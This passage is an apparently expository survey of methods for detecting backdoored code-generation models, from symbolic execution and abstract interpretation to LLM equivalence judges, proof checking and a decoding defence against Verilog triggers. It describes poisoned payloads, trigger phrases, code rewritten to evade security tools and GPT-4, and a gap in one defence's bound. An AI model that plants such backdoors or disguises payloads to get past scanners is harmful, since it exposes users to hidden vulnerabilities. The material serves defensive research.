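Tests can show that two programs differ, but they can't show that the programs are equivalent unless they cover every input. A single name containing `<` tells the two Flask completions apart when thousands of ordinary names don't, so the choice of inputs matters more than their number. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they edited 418 short Python programs and used each program's tests to confirm which edits changed its behaviour. They had to add an edge case to eight of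 the test suites, and they discarded edits to code that the tests never ran because the tests couldn't confirm that anything had changed.

A scanner that looks for a known flaw can run the code on inputs that would expose it. For cross-site scripting, it can pass `<b>` as the visitor's name and check whether the page contains `<b>` unescaped. For disabled certificate checks, it can connect the code to a server with an invalid certificate. If the code accepts the connection, it has the flaw, however the model wrote it.

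Completions are hard to run, partly because CodeScan cuts them off at 60 tokens, often in the middle of a statement. A completion may also open `order.html` or call a function defined only in another project, so the scanner would have to supply a stand-in for each missing file or function. Code from a suspect model also needs a sandbox, and a time limit in case it never halts. CodeScan avoids these problems by parsing lines without running them, and it puts any line it can't parse in a group of its own.

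Even code that runs may not show the flaw. Some of the poisoned completions that Yan and colleagues print end in `jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()`, which passes nothing to the template. A test that sends a script as the visitor's name would find nothing wrong, because the name never reaches the page. That result would be correct for that page, but the completion is still good evidence that the model has learned the payload.

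### Solvers and symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. Take the four equivalent endings of the Flask payload that CodeScan's placeholders fail to merge, some of which store the template, its text or the finished page in a variable first. Symbolic execution replaces each variable with the expression it holds, so all four return the same result:

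```
render(Template(read(f)), name)
```

In the earlier example with groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4 completions, CodeScan kept none. Grouping by symbolic result would put all 20 together. This method can treat `Template` and `render` as black boxes.

Symbolic execution follows each branch of a program and records the condition for taking it. An SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, can then look for an input on which two programs differ. For the earlier pair of functions that return the larger of two whole numbers, one using `a > b` and the other `a >= b`, the solver finds no such input whether `a` is greater than, smaller than or equal to `b`. This proves the functions equivalent without trying every pair of integers. In the study of student-written mutants, an optimiser failed to recognise this edit as equivalent.

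Loops are harder because each repetition adds another branch, and there may be no limit to the number of repetitions. Many tools therefore unroll a loop a fixed number of times, so their proofs cover only runs that stay within that limit. For example, a tool that unrolls ten repetitions can't distinguish `for i in range(n)` from `for i in range(min(n, 10))`, because the two differ only when `n` is greater than 10.

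*Program Equivalence for Assisted Grading of Functional Programs (Extended Version)* (Clune, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that takes two programs apart side by side and builds a formula that is valid only if the programs are equivalent. An SMT solver then checks the formula. Clune and colleagues proved that the tool never treats programs that behave differently as equivalent, and used it to group more than 4,000 student submissions. It can match two versions of mergesort written in different styles, but not mergesort with quicksort. They wanted to keep different algorithms separate because students who choose different algorithms need different feedback.

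The tool works only on purely functional programs, which don't change stored data as they run, so it can't handle much of the code in a web application. A solver also can't account for a library's behaviour, such as Jinja2's default escaping setting, unless someone describes it.

### Tracking data with abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with rough descriptions and works out what could happen on any run. To look for cross-site scripting, an analysis might use only two descriptions. A string is "raw" if it may contain a visitor's text unescaped, and "clean" if it can't. The rules are:

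1. The visitor's name is raw.
2. `html.escape(...)` returns a clean string.
3. Joining strings gives a raw string if any of them is raw.
4. After an `if`, a variable is raw if either branch could leave it raw.
5. Returning a raw string produces a warning.

Here are three ways to finish a function that greets a visitor:

```python
# A
shown = name
return "<h1>" + shown + "</h1>"

# B
shown = html.escape(name)
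return "<h1>" + shown + "</h1>"

# C
if name.isalpha():
    shown = name
else:
    shown = html.escape(name)
return "<h1>" + shown + "</h1>"
```

The analysis gives these results:

| Version | `shown` | Returned page | Warning? | Real flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raw | raw | yes | yes |
| B | clean | clean | no | no |
| C | raw after one branch, clean after the other, so raw | raw | yes | no |

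The warning about C is a false alarm, because `name.isalpha()` is true only if every character in the name is a letter, and such a name can't contain a script tag. B and C are equivalent because `html.escape` leaves letters unchanged. Adding a third description, "letters only", would remove this false alarm, but other safe programs would need further descriptions.

In return, the analysis catches every flaw of the kind it checks for, as long as its rules describe the language and its libraries correctly. If it gives no warning, a visitor's text can't reach the page unescaped on any run. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, explain that abstract interpretation has this guarantee by construction, but that analysis rarely avoids losing some precision. Whether it loses precision depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes, as B and C show.

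Applying an analysis only to programs that it handles precisely would avoid false alarms, but Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that, for any non-trivial set of descriptions, no program can list exactly those programs. A program can, however, produce a list that includes at least one version of every function that has a precisely analysable version. Such a list is of limited use to a scanner, because matching a completion to its counterpart on the list requires recognising that the two are equivalent.

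Everyday security tools usually don't aim for this guarantee. They look for known patterns and data flows, which limits false alarms but misses some flaws. According to Yan and colleagues, such tools can recognise the payloads in three of the four attack families they tested. The payloads in the fourth can evade five widely used tools, including CodeQL and Semgrep.

A fully cautious analysis could also make a scanner like CodeScan flag clean models, because CodeScan flags a model as soon as it finds one recurring pattern with the flaw. If clean models often wrote code like C, a single false alarm about that pattern would flag them all.

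### Asking a language model about the flaw

CodeScan leaves the final judgement to a language model, which can read an incomplete fragment and already knows a good deal about common libraries. To choose one, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 insecure snippets covering 15 kinds of flaw. GPT-4 had rewritten half of them to evade conventional security tools and the other half to evade GPT-4 itself. Each model either had to list the flaws in a snippet or had to decide whether it contained a flaw that the prompt named. The table shows the share of snippets in which each model found the flaw:

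| Model | Evades tools, flaw not named | Evades tools, flaw named | Evades GPT-4, flaw not named | Evades GPT-4, flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

GPT-4 scored low on the second half partly because the snippets were designed to fool it. The newer models did much better, and naming the flaw helped them too. GPT-5 mini found the flaw in only 4 of the 10 Jinja2 snippets disguised from security tools when the prompt didn't name it, but in all 10 when the prompt did. CodeScan always names the flaw, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. Even so, some rewritten code still misled newer models.

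The benchmark can't measure false alarms, because every snippet in it is insecure. A program that labelled every snippet insecure would score 100%. This gap is serious because most of the recurring code in a scan is harmless. In CodeScan's tests, the language model sometimes flagged invalid code, a mistake that a parser or a test run could often catch.

### Can language models tell whether two programs are equivalent?

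A scanner could also group completions by asking a language model whether two of them are equivalent. Saghatchian and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 pairs of Python programs that differed by one to five small edits. Some edits preserved behaviour, such as renaming a variable, adding dead code or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others changed it, such as swapping `and` with `or`.

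Accuracy ranged from 55.49% for GPT-4.1-nano to 99.69% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4.1-nano classified nearly every pair as different and correctly identified only 11.64% of the equivalent pairs. Using it to group code would produce false splits for most equivalent pairs.

A model could judge equivalence correctly without identifying what had changed. Mistral-Small-24B correctly judged whether two programs were equivalent 94.71% of the time, but when they differed, it identified the edit responsible in only 54.44% of cases. No model reconstructed the full sequence of edits for more than 39.27% of pairs.

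Programs written by different people are harder to compare than edited copies. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested models on programming contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. They counted two solutions as equivalent if both passed all the tests for a problem, so some of these pairs may behave differently on untested inputs. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly classified 97% of pairs in an older benchmark of short, edited programs. On the contest solutions, it recognised 80% to 84% of equivalent pairs in the same language, and 83% to 93% of non-equivalent ones.

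Some smaller models gave the same answer for almost every pair. Mistral-7B labelled all the equivalent pairs as equivalent, but also at least 97% of the non-equivalent ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 50%, the same as random guessing. Even o4-mini often changed its answer when Sun and colleagues repeated a question with identical settings. They conclude that current models don't reliably judge equivalence, either within a language or across languages.

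Many of the models in these two studies are small or more than a year old, so the results probably understate what the best models can do now. A scanner's snippets are also much shorter than most contest solutions. But twenty completions make 190 pairs, so a model that is right 97% of the time would still get about six wrong. Its answers may also contradict each other, which can leave no consistent way to group the completions, as with similarity scores.

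### Proofs that a program can check

A language model's answer is more trustworthy if it comes with a proof that another program can check. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models for such proofs for 200 pairs of equivalent programs, written in two small languages invented for the study.

Each proof consists of claims about how the values in one program relate to those in the other. Suppose one program runs `x := x + 1` while the other runs `y := y + 2`. If *y* = 2*x* beforehand, then *y* = 2*x* afterwards, because *y* + 2 = 2(*x* + 1). If these lines are the bodies of two loops that run the same number of times, the relation still holds when the loops end. Such a proof can therefore cover loops of any length without unrolling them.

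The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs that the models wrote without feedback. When the models could see which steps had failed and revise them, it accepted 80%. The two strongest models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5, both exceeded 97%. Opus 5.5 improved the most, from 54.5% to 97.5%.

The checker matters because a model can reach the right answer by a faulty argument. Opus 5.5 correctly judged that two programs that compute a row of pixels of the Mandelbrot set were equivalent, but it wrote that the variables *x* and *y* have the same values in both programs at the start of each pass through the outer loop. In one run, they are 0 and 0 in one program and 5 and 0 in the other, because the programs reset them at different points. With the checker's help, Opus 5.5 produced a valid proof for this pair. The models weren't a reliable substitute for the checker, since they accepted 27 of 411 claims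 that a solver had refuted.

None of this contradicts the undecidability of equivalence, which rules out a method that always halts with the right answer for every pair. A proof checker only has to verify each step of one finite proof, which a computer can always do if the rules are simple enough. If the proof passes and the rules are sound, the two programs are equivalent. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the programs differ, because the model may have missed the right argument or the proof system may not contain a proof. A scanner that merges only proven pairs will therefore never merge programs that aren't equivalent, but it will always leave some equivalent programs unmerged.

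Wang and colleagues' results have limits. The researchers kept only pairs that their solver-based checker could validate, so the hardest pairs may be missing. A model could also leave claims unproved for the solver to check, and the solver unrolls loops only a limited number of times. On the tasks that both models completed, such claims covered 77% of the code for GPT-6-Luna and 7% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Much of what GPT-6-Luna "proved" was therefore checked only up to that limit. The two languages also have only integers, with no files, strings or libraries.

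Proving all 190 pairs for every candidate token would be far too slow for a scanner. Proving rewrite rules in advance would be more practical. Once someone has proved that `x = value; return x` is equivalent to `return value`, a normaliser can apply the rule to millions of completions with very little computation.

### Suppressing a trigger without comparing programs

A defence can also work while the model is writing, without comparing finished programs. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. In the attacks it studies, the payload is a hidden register that copies a circuit's inputs and could leak them. The register doesn't affect the circuit's outputs, so the circuit passes all its functional tests. A canonical form based only on outputs, even a perfect one, would therefore group the infected circuit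 with the clean one.

The defence relies on attackers preferring triggers that don't affect the circuit's function, such as "security" or "Make sure the code is correct". Yang and colleagues expect this preference because changing a functional requirement, such as "8-bit", changes what the circuit should do and could make it fail its tests.

A small language model first reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, it shortens "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" to "8-bit synchronous counter". The code model then processes both the full and the shortened request, and scores every possible next token for each. The defence combines the two sets of scores:

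combined = short + *w* × (full − short), where *w* = e^(−*βD*).

*D* is the root mean square difference between the two sets of scores, and *β* is 1.5 by default. If the extra wording hardly matters and *D* is 0.1, then *w* is 0.86, so the model mostly follows the full request. If the extra wording contains a trigger and *D* is 2, then *w* is 0.05, and the model almost ignores it.

In tests on three code models and three kinds of trigger, the defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 89% to under 3%. Models with the defence wrote, on average, at least as many correct circuits as clean models without it. Having GPT-5 paraphrase each request instead left a success rate of about 24% on one of the two benchmarks.

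Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much influence a trigger can keep, but they assume that *D* is about as large as the trigger's effect on the scores that matter. This assumption can fail because *D* averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token by 10 and left the other 31,999 unchanged, *D* would be only 0.06 and *w* would be 0.92. The triggers they tested probably affected many scores at once, since the test results were good.

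The defence doesn't stop poisoning that needs no trigger, because the shortened request would also lead to the payload. It would also fail if the trigger were part of the functional requirements or the surrounding code, as with AISLE's models that reacted to Linux kernel files. Yang and colleagues call it a first line of defence and recommend following it with functional tests and formal verification. It protects someone who has to use a suspect model, but it doesn't identify the payload or show whether the model is poisoned.

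### Combining a cheap filter with a costlier check

The slower methods become affordable if a cheap filter first discards most of the code. CodeScan's structural filter, for example, cut the average cost of a scan for the certificate flaw from $2.68 to less than 2 cents.

The language model can correct some of the filter's mistakes, but only if the relevant code reaches it:

| What goes wrong in the filter | What the language model receives | Can it correct the mistake? |
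|---|---|---|
| Harmless code recurs, such as a list of months | the harmless code | yes, by finding no flaw |
| The payload is split into groups that are too small | only the harmless lines before the split | no |
| Secure and insecure calls share a group, and most are secure | a secure call | no |

A better language model can't make up for a filter that discards the payload. Suppose the payload's most common form appears in 30% of completions, and the rest all differ. As calculated earlier, CodeScan's filter then keeps that form 58% of the time. If the language model recognises 98% of the payloads it receives, the scanner finds the payload from that token 57% of the time. A perfect language model would raise this only to 58%.

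The scanner would lose fewer payloads if it let more code through. For mixed groups, it could send the language model a few of the original completions along with the recovered line, so that the model also receives the insecure calls. For false splits, it could add a second filter that ignores structure and counts how many completions use a sensitive function. In the example with groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4, this filter would keep all 20 completions because they all call `jinja2.Template`. It would miss disguised calls, but the structural filter might catch those.

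False alarms are a bigger obstacle to a looser filter than cost. Even ten times as many calls would cost less than 20 cents per scan for the certificate flaw. But if the language model wrongly flags one harmless pattern in a thousand, as in the earlier example, letting through 2,000 patterns instead of 200 would raise the chance of a false alarm on a clean model from 18% to 86%. How far a designer can safely loosen the filter therefore depends on the language model's false alarm rate, and a benchmark would need to include secure snippets to measure it.
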